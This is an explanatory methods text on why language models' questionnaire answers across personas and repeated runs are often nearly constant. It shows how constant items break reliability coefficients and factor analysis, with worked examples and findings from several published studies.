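| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The two smaller models approached human variety at temperature 2, though their answers also became less typical of what people say. The variety of Qwen2.5's answers hardly changed. For "beach" at temperature 1, it answered "sand" in all 100 runs, whereas 47% of people gave that answer and the rest gave 29 others. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that Qwen's top answer has a far higher raw score than any alternative, so even halving the gap leaves it dominant. They suspect that larger models generally give more uniform answers. But Qwen was the only large model tested and came from a different developer than the other two, so the experiment can't separate the effect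 of size from that of Qwen's other differences. The task also used no personas, so the results apply to repeated runs of one prompt.

### How far a persona moves the answer

Even highly concentrated answers give a varied column if changing the persona changes the preferred answer.

In Suchecki and Florès' European study it often did. GPT-5-mini, at its fixed temperature of 1, gave the same answer all three times for 58% of the combinations of persona and question, yet on most questions its answers varied a good deal between personas. To compare models and people on one scale, Suchecki and Florès use

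$$\text{persona-explained variance} = R^2 \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{model answers})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{human answers})}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the model's own answers that the persona attributes predict. Among people, this comes to 0.19 on average. For GPT-5-mini it varied enormously from one question to the next, as these six of the 15 questions show. The second column gives the persona attribute that contributed most, with its share of the persona-explained variance.

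| Question | Strongest attribute | Persona-explained variance | Most common answer, GPT-5-mini | Most common answer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience | Following rules (67%) | 1.22 | 44% | 40% |
| Personal responsibility for climate change | Caring for nature (62%) | 0.64 | 25% | 17% |
| Most people can be trusted | Country (23%) | 0.54 | 33% | 19% |
| Life satisfaction | Household income (36%) | 0.41 | 42% | 27% |
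| Confidence in taking part in politics | Years of education (24%) | 0.24 | 52% | 33% |
| Interest in politics | Equal treatment (13%) | 0.05 | 89% | 35% |

On obedience, differences between personas alone produced more variance than all the differences between real people. The persona text included the person's answer to a related question about how much following rules mattered to them, and GPT-5-mini's answers closely matched it. Suchecki and Florès call this pattern semantic anchoring. Among people, the same values matter less and country often matters more. For example, on reducing income differences, the value placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the persona-explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 14% in the human answers.

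By contrast, none of the 31 attributes describes interest in politics, and 89% of GPT-5-mini's answers and 80% of Gemini's were "quite interested". A fifth of the real respondents answered "not at all interested", compared with 0.1% of the models' replies. The persona still predicted 41% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, but that variance was only 13% of the human variance. An item can therefore have a high $R^2$ even when its answers are almost constant.

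These are correlations, so Suchecki and Florès also ran an experiment with 1,000 personas. For each question, they withheld the three attributes that had contributed most to GPT-5-mini's answers. About half of the persona-explained variance disappeared, and the remaining attributes made up for only 14 to 19% of what the withheld ones had contributed. The persona description therefore affects the answers, and a few relevant attributes account for much of the effect. Attributes can also affect answers to questions they don't closely match. No listed value is about trust, yet answers on whether most people can be trusted varied a good deal, depending on a mixture of country, understanding different people and helping others.

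When a few values drive many answers, the answers also become correlated. Suchecki and Florès measured this with an index that is 15 if the answers to the 15 questions are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. People scored 9.7, Gemini 5.0 and GPT-5-mini 5.3.

Ahn and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. They subtracted each item's average human answer from the real answers and from the model's predictions, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result was only 4.4% with the fullest personas. Predicting each participant's answer from the average of the other participants' answers scored 76.9 for accuracy, slightly above the model's 75.8, on a scale where 100 means exact agreement.

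Suchecki and Florès, however, measure how much the answers change from persona to persona, whereas Ahn and colleagues measure whether they change in the direction of the right person. A model's answers can vary a lot between personas and still match the real people poorly. Gemini's answers in the European study correlated at 0.28 with those of the people behind the personas, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. Squaring these correlations gives 8% and 7%, not far from GPT-4.1's 4.4%. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among participants, the 4.4% fell to at most 0.04%, so GPT-4.1 was not ignoring its personas.

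There is also a real difference in spread. GPT-4.1 used fewer effective answer categories than people did on 99% of the items, while Gemini, also at temperature zero, had more variance than people on six of the 15 questions. The content of the personas could plausibly explain this. Ahn and colleagues' items came from 18 unrelated studies, so much of a participant's earlier survey record would have had little relevance to any one of them. In a second dataset, they compared ten items about support for policies with 29 items on other subjects. Counting only the part specific to each question, GPT-4.1-mini's predictions captured 13.4% of the variance in people's deviations on the policy items and 0.4% on the others. People's stable opinions accounted for about half of the variance in both sets of items. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the personas lacked relevant information on the 29 items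 or the model failed to use it.

The evidence so far suggests that a persona mostly changes a model's answers to items related to its description and leaves many other answers near the one the model prefers. The Singapore study fits this, since its personas were purely demographic and a model couldn't infer from them what the person thinks about immigration.

### Possible causes of the concentration

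The explanation researchers mention most for concentrated answers is post-training, in which developers train a model that already predicts text to answer the way people want an assistant to. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, made a model's output less varied than training on example answers did. They add that this doesn't establish the cause in Gemini or GPT-5-mini. Neither they nor Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the explanation directly by giving the same questionnaire to one model before and after post-training.

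Ahn and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained further on people's own survey answers. At the same temperature of zero, the spread of its predictions on the median item rose from 63% to 93% of the human standard deviation. Further training can thus undo much of the narrowing, but here the average gap between the model's item means and the human ones also grew, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. Nor does training on human answers reliably restore the spread, since the model with 28 constant outcomes had also learned from such answers and its median spread was just 49% of the human one. The three models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested had all received instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and still ranged from 1.4 to 14.5 different answers at temperature 1. The presence of post-training can't explain that range, although its kind and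 amount might.

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, could also lead every persona to choose the same option. Both models in the European study were more interested in politics than the real respondents, felt more responsible for climate change and agreed less that children should learn obedience. On average, their answers to a question were about half a human standard deviation from the human mean. Suchecki and Florès consider the direction of these shifts compatible with social desirability but didn't test that explanation. Testing it would have required rewording the items so that a different answer looked good.

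A preference for respectable answers can't fully explain the concentration. "Sand" is no more respectable an answer to "beach" than "sea", and GPT-3.5 switched from conservative to liberal when Park and colleagues changed the order of the options but not their content. Option order deserves more attention as a cause, because it is easy to test and can completely determine the answer, as it did for GPT-3.5. Suchecki and Florès always listed the options in the same order, so some of the concentration they found could come from an option's position.

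Researchers have tested thin personas more than any other cause of concentrated answers. The interview study's simplest prompt contained only background on the research and the questionnaire, so all 19 simulated respondents received the same text. Adding the person's interview raised the variance of Claude's and GPT's answers, while Gemini's rose with demographic details alone. Ahn and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 at temperature zero and changed only the persona description. The match with people's deviations rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. This measures accuracy rather than spread, but it confirms that richer descriptions make the answers differ in more of the places where people's answers differ.

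Missing information can't account for everything GPT-4.1 got wrong. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same survey records they had used to build the personas. For people it hadn't seen, the regression reached 9.0%, twice GPT-4.1's figure. It had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each item. But the records clearly held information about how people differ that GPT-4.1 didn't turn into different answers, even with the full text in its prompt.

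## What a constant item does to reliability coefficients

Psychologists usually check how reliable a questionnaire is before they interpret its scores, so a reliability coefficient is often the first statistic that a constant item distorts. The theory behind these coefficients treats an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus an error $E$, a model that Suchecki and Florès take from Lord and Novick's work of 1968. The true score is the average that a respondent would reach over endless repetitions under the same conditions. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

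$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

A reliability of 0.80 means that 80% of the variance in scores comes from consistent differences between respondents. If the respondents all have the same true score, reliability is 0, however good the questions are. If there is no measurement error either, everyone gets the same score every time and the formula becomes 0/0.

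*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for human questionnaires, and many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum. Low reliability limits how strongly a score can correlate with other measures, because its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, for example, can't have a correlation above 0.63 with any outcome.

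### Alpha on the five-persona table

Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers estimate reliability from how strongly the items vary together. The most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items with variances $s_j^2$ and a total score with variance $s_T^2$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, their covariances make the total vary more and alpha goes up.

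In the invented table of five personas, items A, B and C have variances of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The personas' totals on these three items are 7, 9, 10, 12 and 7, with a variance of 4.5. Alpha is therefore $\frac{3}{2}(1 - 2/4.5)$, or 0.83. Item D, which every persona answered with a 4, adds 4 to every total, so the sum of the item variances and the variance of the totals stay the same. But the number of items, $k$, rises from 3 to 4, so alpha falls to $\frac{4}{3}(1 - 2/4.5)$, or 0.74.

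The drop is an artefact, because adding 4 to everyone's total doesn't change who scores higher or by how much, and it adds no error, so the total is exactly as reliable as before. Alpha falls because its estimate of true-score variance assumes that every item reflects the trait equally strongly, and a constant item doesn't reflect it at all. The variance of a total is the sum of $k$ item variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, with each pair counted twice. Item variances contain error, so alpha replaces each of them with the average covariance, which in theory contains none. The estimate is therefore $k^2$ times the average covariance, and alpha is that estimate divided by the variance of the total, which is 4.5 with or without item D. For A, B and C the average covariance is 0.417, so the estimate is 3.75 and alpha is 0.83. Item D adds three covariances of zero, which halves the average to 0.208.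 Sixteen times that is only 3.33, so alpha falls to 0.74.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If $m$ of the $k$ items vary, the expression in brackets is the same with and without the constant items, and only the factor in front changes. Keeping the constants multiplies alpha by

$$\frac{k}{k-1}\times\frac{m-1}{m}$$

For a questionnaire with ten items the effect looks like this:

| Varying items out of 10 | Multiplier | Alpha of all 10 if the varying items alone have 0.75 |
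|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

If six items on a ten-item questionnaire vary, an alpha of 0.75 for those six becomes 0.69 for the full questionnaire. This falls below the customary 0.70 threshold, even though the constant items don't change anyone's score relative to anyone else's. The multiplier is also the highest alpha the full questionnaire can reach, since the alpha of the varying items can't exceed 1. If only two of the ten items vary, alpha can't exceed 0.56 even if those two agree perfectly.

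Researchers who correct correlations for unreliability carry this error into their results, because the correction divides a correlation by the square root of the reliability. An observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.46 with an alpha of 0.75 and 0.48 with an alpha of 0.69. The error is small, but it makes the relationship look stronger than it should.

Alpha is uninformative when only one item varies or none do. If only one item varies, the total has the same variance as that item, the bracket is $1 - 1$, and alpha is 0. If every item is constant, the sum of the item variances and the variance of the total are both zero, and alpha is 0/0. Otherwise, alpha depends only on the ratio of the summed item variances to the total variance, so it can stay high when all the variances shrink together. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), alpha stayed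 near 0.94 for synthetic answers with about half the variance of human answers.

### Coefficients that need correlations

Alpha survives one constant item because it needs only variances. Several related coefficients start from correlations, and a constant item has none.

Standardised alpha is the value alpha would take if every item were first rescaled to the same variance. With $\bar r$ for the average correlation between items, it is

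$$\alpha_{\text{std}} = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

For A, B and C, the average correlation is 0.64 and standardised alpha is 0.84. Adding D makes three of the six correlations 0/0, so the average and alpha are undefined. Replacing the undefined correlations with zeros would give an alpha of 0.65, but that value would depend on three correlations that were not measured.

TIBCO's *Reliability and Item Analysis*, a manual page for statistical software, describes how one program handles constant items. It warns that it can't compute a correlation matrix, and the user either removes the zero-variance items or continues without the matrix. If the user continues, the program computes alpha with the ordinary formula, and according to the manual the constant items affect only the factor $k/(k-1)$. Two researchers with the same data can report an alpha of 0.83 or 0.74 depending on which option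 they chose.

An item-total correlation is the correlation between one item and the sum of the others, and researchers use it to find weak items. It is 0.67 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.67 for C, with or without D, because adding a constant to the sum doesn't change the correlation. D's own correlation is undefined. Many programs also report what alpha would be without each item. Here, removing D raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.83, which normally suggests that an item measures something different from the rest. D may well measure the same thing, but five identical answers can't show whether it does.

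McDonald's omega avoids alpha's assumption that all items reflect the trait equally. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends it over alpha for this reason. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė give the formula as

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum_j \theta_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the loading of item $j$ and $\theta_j^2$ is the part of its variance that the trait doesn't explain. On paper omega deals with constants better than alpha does. The covariances of A, B and C fit loadings of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, with unexplained variances of 0.25, 0 and 0.25 (the zero is a quirk of such a small table), and omega is 4/4.5, or 0.89. Item D would add a loading of 0 and an unexplained variance of 0, so omega would stay at 0.89. But the loadings have to come from a factor analysis, and if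 that analysis starts from correlations, as it often does, a single constant item stops it before there is anything to put into the formula.

### Four ratings from Claude

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, encountered this problem with a scale of only four items. They repeated a psychology experiment, originally run with 199 people, in which participants learn that a man and a woman both performed surgery. A "Person X" then says the man is more likely to be a doctor, and participants rate how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement is, from 1 to 7. Vitali and Banaji held 210 separate conversations with each of two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at temperature 1 and without personas, so each row of their response table is one conversation.

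Alpha was 0.92 for the people and 0.88 for GPT-4o. The supplement lists "No variance" for Claude, which gave the lowest rating on all four items in 99.5% of the conversations.

Not all the items were strictly constant. The published figure of 99.5% of 210 conversations works out to 209, so one conversation was different. The supplement also reports a $t$ statistic of 2,519 for Claude's average rating against the midpoint of the scale, which is exactly what 839 ratings of 1 and a single 2 would give. The ratings for fairness and justness had no variance, so the 2 must have been for accuracy or intelligence. With one varying item out of four, the formula gives an alpha of 0 rather than 0/0. Leaving the cell without a number was the better choice, because a reader would take an alpha of 0 to mean that the four items are unrelated.

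In a later experiment, Claude answered the same items in 840 conversations. It rated the statement 1 for fairness and justness every time, 1 for accuracy 99.6% of the time and 1 for intelligence 96.3% of the time. Because two of the four items were constant, alpha could not have exceeded 0.67, whatever the answers to the other two.

Claude's alpha on the same four items varied widely across other scenarios. It was 0.95 when the man and woman had extinguished a fire and Person X thought the man more likely to be a firefighter, 0.80 when they had poured concrete, and 0.47 when they had carved up a pig and the job was butcher. People's alphas stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 in all three. In the firefighter scenario, Claude itself said in 61% of conversations that the man was more likely to have the job, so its ratings varied between conversations. In the butcher scenario it never said this, and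 nearly all its ratings were 1. Reliability depends on the answers as well as the questionnaire, so an alpha from one scenario or group of respondents doesn't carry over to another.

Claude had no personas, so the rows behind the 0.95 differ only through random sampling and the order in which the prompt mentioned the man and the woman. All four ratings in a conversation follow from the same earlier text, so a conversation that starts out favourable to Person X is likely to stay favourable. Alpha counts this as a consistent difference between respondents, although each "respondent" lasts for only one conversation.

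### Agreement on the order of items

Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked six models to rate how strongly they would express 12 emotions. They too treated repeated runs as participants, and they calculated alpha for each model, each persona and each of four types of emotion, such as negative emotions that express individuality (anger and frustration). The alphas lay between about −0.19 and 0.19. Alpha is negative when the covariances between items add up to less than zero, and a negative alpha can't be a share of variance.

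Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the collapse to the models' nearly deterministic answers and to low correlations between emotions of the same type. The correlations were probably low simply because each prompt asked for one emotion and ran 190 times independently. Run 17 for anger therefore has no connection to run 17 for frustration. Matching runs by number produces unrelated columns, whose alphas would scatter around zero even if the answers varied as much as people's do. Claude's four ratings, however, came from one conversation, so they could vary together.

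As a replacement, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used Kendall's W, a measure of how far several raters agree on the order of the things they rate. Suppose $n$ runs each rank $k$ items from lowest to highest, and $R_j$ is the sum of the ranks that item $j$ receives. Without ties,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)^2}{n^2(k^3-k)}$$

W ranges from 0, when the orders cancel out and the rank sums are equal, to 1, when every run produces the same order and the rank sums are as far apart as possible. Averaged over the models, W was 0.76 between runs of the same model and 0.66 between different models, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues call moderate to strong reliability.

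Kendall's W measures how closely respondents agree on the order of the items, while Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the items separate the respondents. Suppose five personas all answer 2, 3, 4 and 5 to items A to D. They order the items identically, so W is 1, but every item has zero variance, so alpha is 0/0. Now suppose one persona answers 1 to every item, the next answers 2 to every item, and so on up to 5. Alpha is 1 because every item separates the personas in the same way. W is 0 because no persona rates any item above another, or 0/0 after the usual correction for ties.

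W therefore tends to rise as respondents become more alike, the same condition that breaks alpha. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' second replacement, Fleiss' kappa, has the same property. It measures how often two runs choose the same scale point, beyond what chance would produce. Its highest values for all four types of emotion, from 0.91 to 0.98, came from Qwen with the American persona, which had used fewer scale points than any other model. W and kappa can show that a model uses the rating scale in a stable way, which was partly what Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted to know, but they don't measure whether a questionnaire can distinguish one respondent from another. A W of 0.9 could be a problem for anyone who wants to compare personas, because it could mean that the personas answer too similarly.

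### Why perfect repetition is not high reliability

In human research, the most direct check of reliability is to give the same people the same questionnaire twice, often a few weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. The Big Five Inventory-2, a well-tested personality questionnaire, has correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks, according to *From Prompts to Constructs*. A model at temperature zero should easily exceed that range, because it gives mostly the same answers each time.

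A test-retest correlation needs respondents who differ. If 100 personas all get the same score both times, the correlation is undefined (0/0). If one persona scores a single point higher than the other 99 both times, the correlation is exactly 1. A single model without personas provides only one pair of scores, which isn't enough to compute a correlation. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) therefore has one model fill in the questionnaire several times and measures how stable the results are. This is sensible, but it captures only the error part of the reliability ratio.

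Greedy decoding is a setting that makes the error variance small. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, estimated that sampling at temperature 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated gradings, depending on the model. One model was fully deterministic at temperature zero. The grades were consistent but still wrong, in a direction that differed from model to model. The audit concludes that averaging more of them only "sharpens a biased estimate".

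Highly repeatable answers can still have low reliability. For a single answer from a persona, reliability is the intraclass correlation, which is the between-persona variance divided by the sum of the between-persona and within-persona variances. On "I don't like changes", GPT-5.4-mini answered 2 in all but eight draws. If those eight answers were each one point away, its intraclass correlation on this item would be roughly 0.3, because the within-persona variance would be small but the between-persona variance would be even smaller. On whole scales, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found intraclass correlations from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, compared with a published human figure of 0.78. GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.67.

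In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a reliability coefficient of about 0.97 on two survey questions across ten repeated runs for each of 340 simulated respondents. The paper warns that this describes consistency between runs, not agreement with the real person's answer. That agreement can be low. On "I don't like changes", the average answers of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's personas correlated at only 0.05 with the answers of the employees they were based on.

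Lin says a claim that a language model is reliable should cover three things: the same prompt run again with the same settings, the same question in different words or formats, and the same instrument under other settings or model versions. Temperature zero helps only with the first, and even there Lin advises testing, because rounding, server changes and unannounced model updates can alter the output. Results in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) support this advice. GPT-5.2 sorted a set of items ten times, and the sorts correlated at only 0.73 on average at temperature zero, slightly less than the 0.75 at temperature 0.7.

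Lin suggests running the whole questionnaire 5 to 100 times independently, or until the 95% confidence interval of the mean narrows to, say, ±0.2 points on a five-point scale. The second rule needs a minimum number of runs when answers are nearly constant. Five identical answers give an interval of zero width and so satisfy the rule at once, but a model that gives some other answer 45% of the time would still produce five identical answers in about one try out of 20. Answers also match perfectly if the research pipeline stores replies and returns the stored copy when a prompt is repeated, because the model has answered only once. Lin recommends switching off this storage or adding a unique identifier to each prompt.

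Repeatable answers often change when a question is reworded. GPT-3.5's political orientation flipped when Park and colleagues reversed the answer options, although each version of the question looked almost perfectly reliable on its own. Vitali and Banaji found a similar effect from the order of questions. They told Claude that one of two hospital workers, a doctor and a nurse, had recently performed surgery, and asked for the probability that this person was the doctor. At temperature 1, Claude answered 100% in all 210 conversations in which it had first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its answers varied, with a median of 95%, when that question came last at the same temperature. A researcher who had tried only the first order would have found a constant item and couldn't have known that moving one question could make it vary.

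People also change their answers, so a model meant to stand in for them should do so about as often. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated questions and paraphrased questions separately, and compares the model's consistency on each with that of people who answered more than once. A model counts as a mismatch if it repeats itself either more or less often than people do.

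## Why factor analysis and item response models fail on constant items

A reliable score can still mix several traits, so psychologists usually follow a reliability check with factor analysis. They use it to find a small number of unobserved traits, or factors, that would explain the correlations among the items. In exploratory factor analysis, every item may load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor, and the program tests how well that structure reproduces the data. A constant item can stop either kind of analysis before the program estimates any loadings.

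### What the factor model predicts

With several traits, the model for the answer to item $j$ is

$$x_j = \mu_j + \lambda_{j1}w_1 + \dots + \lambda_{jm}w_m + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the item's average answer, $w_1$ to $w_m$ are the respondent's levels on $m$ traits, and each $\lambda$ is the item's loading on one of them. If the $\varepsilon$ terms are unrelated to the traits and to each other, the model predicts every variance and covariance in the response table:

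$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top} + \Theta$$

Here $\Lambda$ contains the loadings, $\Phi$ the variances and covariances of the traits, and $\Theta$ the part of each item's variance that no trait explains. To fit the model, we choose these numbers so that $\Sigma$ is as close as possible to $S$, the covariance matrix of the actual answers.

The model can describe a constant item, but the calculation that should find the item's loading and unexplained variance fails. For item D in the invented table, which every persona answered with a 4, both values are 0, as in the formula for omega.

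Even a loading of 0 would be hard to interpret. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) defines a loading as the covariance of the item with the trait, divided by the variance of the trait. If the personas differ on the trait, a constant item has a loading of 0. If they all have the same level of the trait, the loading is 0/0, which is undefined, and the item could still be an excellent measure of that trait.

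### Where a constant column stops the calculation

The covariance matrix of the four items is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Most factor analyses start by converting covariances to correlations. For item D, this produces seven entries of 0/0, including D's correlation with itself, so an analysis that needs a complete correlation matrix can't continue.

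Researchers normally check next whether the items have enough in common to form factors at all. Bartlett's test of sphericity tests the hypothesis that every correlation is zero. With $n$ respondents and $k$ items, it uses

$$\chi^2 = -\left(n-1-\frac{2k+5}{6}\right)\ln|R|$$

where $|R|$ is the determinant of the correlation matrix. This number is 1 if the items are uncorrelated, and it approaches 0 as some items become predictable from others. For A, B and C it is 0.25, which gives a $\chi^2$ of 3.0. Significance would require 7.8, but five respondents are very few, and the same correlations from 100 personas would give 135. With D in the table, $R$ has no determinant. Using covariances doesn't help, because a matrix with a row of zeros has a determinant of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

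The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin index, or KMO, compares the ordinary correlations $r_{jk}$ with the partial correlations $p_{jk}$, which are what remains between two items after removing everything they share with the other items:

$$\text{KMO} = \frac{\sum r_{jk}^2}{\sum r_{jk}^2 + \sum p_{jk}^2}$$

If a common trait causes the correlations, the partial correlations should be small and KMO close to 1. For A, B and C, the squared correlations add up to 1.25 and the squared partial correlations to 0.67, so KMO is 0.65. Peereboom and colleagues required a KMO above 0.6. Programs calculate the partial correlations from the inverse of $R$, the matrix equivalent of 1 divided by a number. A matrix with a determinant of 0 has no inverse, just as 1/0 has no value. Programs also use the inverse to calculate each item's squared multiple correlation, the share of its variance that the other items predict, so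 both checks fail when the determinant is 0.

Researchers often decide how many factors to extract by looking at the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of a particular weighted sum of the standardised items, and a common rule is to keep one factor for each eigenvalue above 1. The correlation matrix of A, B and C has eigenvalues of 2.28, 0.50 and 0.22, which suggests one factor. Adding a constant item leaves some entries of the matrix undefined, so its eigenvalues can't be computed.

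The last obstacle is the fitting itself. Maximum likelihood, a standard method, looks for the loadings that minimise

$$F = \ln|\Sigma| + \operatorname{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1}) - \ln|S| - k$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. $F$ is 0 if the model reproduces the data perfectly. With a constant item, $\ln|S|$ is minus infinity, so $F$ is infinite whatever the loadings.

Leaving out $\ln|S|$, which doesn't depend on the loadings, replaces this problem with another, because the program can then improve the fit without limit by reducing D's unexplained variance. A variance of 0.01 contributes −4.6 to $F$, a variance of 0.0001 contributes −9.2, and $F$ has no minimum. Maximum likelihood assumes that answers follow a normal distribution, and a narrower distribution around 4 always fits a column of 4s better.

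Some methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), need neither an inverse nor a logarithm. PCA is a relative of factor analysis that summarises items as weighted sums. It can work directly on the covariances, and would then give D a weight of 0 in every component that has any variance. But researchers usually standardise the items first, which again requires dividing by zero.

### Repeated runs without personas

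In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item questionnaire on five broad personality traits. When the models answered without personas, most items had no variance at temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1, which ruled out both exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis.

Sühr and colleagues then created variation artificially. In one version, the models answered as 100 personas, each described by a few short statements such as "I am a vegan." In another, the researchers set the answer to the first item and had the model answer the remaining 59 in the same conversation. Only a few constant items remained. With personas, GPT-3.5 had one when each prompt included its earlier answers. With preset first answers, GPT-3.5 had two and GPT-4 had one. The researchers dropped these items and could run most of the analyses.

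Removing the constant items made the calculation possible, but no language model's answers showed the five-factor pattern found in people's answers. One confirmatory model, which adds a factor for the general tendency to agree, had worked well on human data but never reached a solution on the language models' answers.

In a later position paper, Sühr and colleagues reran the experiment with GPT-4 alone. The model answered the same questionnaire 100 times at temperature 1, without personas and with its earlier answers in the prompt. Of the 60 items, 18 had no variance, so the PCA covered only the other 42. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a human sample. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait explains 6% of the item's variance for GPT-4 and 36% for people.

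That comparison is not fully direct, because the human loading comes from an analysis of all 60 items, and removing 18 can change what the five components represent. The number of constant items also depends on the procedure. The 2023 experiment used the same version of GPT-4 but labelled the answer options differently, and it found no variance in most items even at temperature 1. In both experiments, Sühr and colleagues recorded refusals as the neutral answer, so an item that a model refused every time would have looked like one it always answered with a 3.

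Peereboom and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2024 with a newer model. They gave two questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo without assigning the models personas. The HEXACO-60 measures six personality traits with ten items each, and the 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale measures four traits, such as sadistic cruelty. They collected 401 responses from each model, at temperatures drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

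All 401 of GPT-4-Turbo's responses were usable, but several items on each questionnaire had no variance, so Bartlett's test, KMO and the squared multiple correlations could not be computed. Peereboom and colleagues excluded the model from every factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, each of the six trait scores varied a little, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.54 to 0.71 for people. Some items for each trait must therefore have varied, but the constant items still prevented factor analysis of the whole questionnaire.

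On the eight items about sadistic cruelty, GPT-4-Turbo chose "not at all like me" all 3,208 times. Among the 365 people in the study, the cruelty score correlated at −0.33 with honesty and humility. For GPT-4-Turbo, this correlation was undefined because its cruelty score never varied. The lack of variation is partly due to the items themselves, since people also averaged only 1.15 on this six-point scale.

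GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's responses to the HEXACO-60 varied enough to pass Bartlett's test and KMO, but confirmatory factor analysis failed for both. The GPT-4 analysis never reached a solution, and the GPT-3.5 analysis produced factor correlations above 1, which are impossible. Exploratory analysis ran for both models, but the first factor in each consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, so it reflected the items' wording more than their content. Further sets of 401 responses at fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1 also produced no sensible structure.

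Both models also failed the KMO check on the dark traits, possibly because the items had too much in common for factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues took the failure to imply that no latent factor existed, but their other checks suggest that the items were strongly related. Bartlett's test rejected the hypothesis that the items were uncorrelated, and the other items predicted more than 90% of the variance of at least one item. Near-duplicate items can lower KMO because two such items stay correlated after the program removes what they share with the rest. GPT-3.5's scores fit this explanation. On all four traits, the mean was about 1.7 and the standard deviation was almost as large, which is roughly what would result if one run in seven answered nearly every item with a 6 and the others answered with a 1.

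### Negative eigenvalues are a different failure

Statistical programs often report that a covariance matrix is "not positive definite". A positive definite matrix has only positive eigenvalues, which means that every weighted sum of the items varies. The message can appear when an eigenvalue is zero or negative, and the two cases have different causes.

A constant item gives the covariance matrix an eigenvalue of zero. For items A to D, the eigenvalues are 1.59, 0.25, 0.16 and 0, and the 0 comes from D. A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is singular, meaning its determinant is 0. Two identical columns of answers also make the covariance matrix singular, as does having no more respondents than items. A researcher who gives 60 items to 50 models gets a singular matrix even if every item varies.

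A negative eigenvalue would mean that some weighted sum of the items has a negative variance, which no set of numbers can have. Covariances calculated from one complete response table therefore never produce one, apart from tiny rounding errors. Negative eigenvalues arise when a program estimates the entries of a matrix separately or when a fitted model contains impossible values. Suppose the estimated correlations are 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between B and C, and 0.2 between A and C. A and C can't both follow B so closely and be almost unrelated to each other. The determinant of this matrix is −0.34, so it has a negative eigenvalue. If a program estimates the correlation between two factors as 1.05, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 2.05 and −0.05. GPT-3.5's impossible factor correlations in Peereboom and colleagues' study are a failure of this kind.

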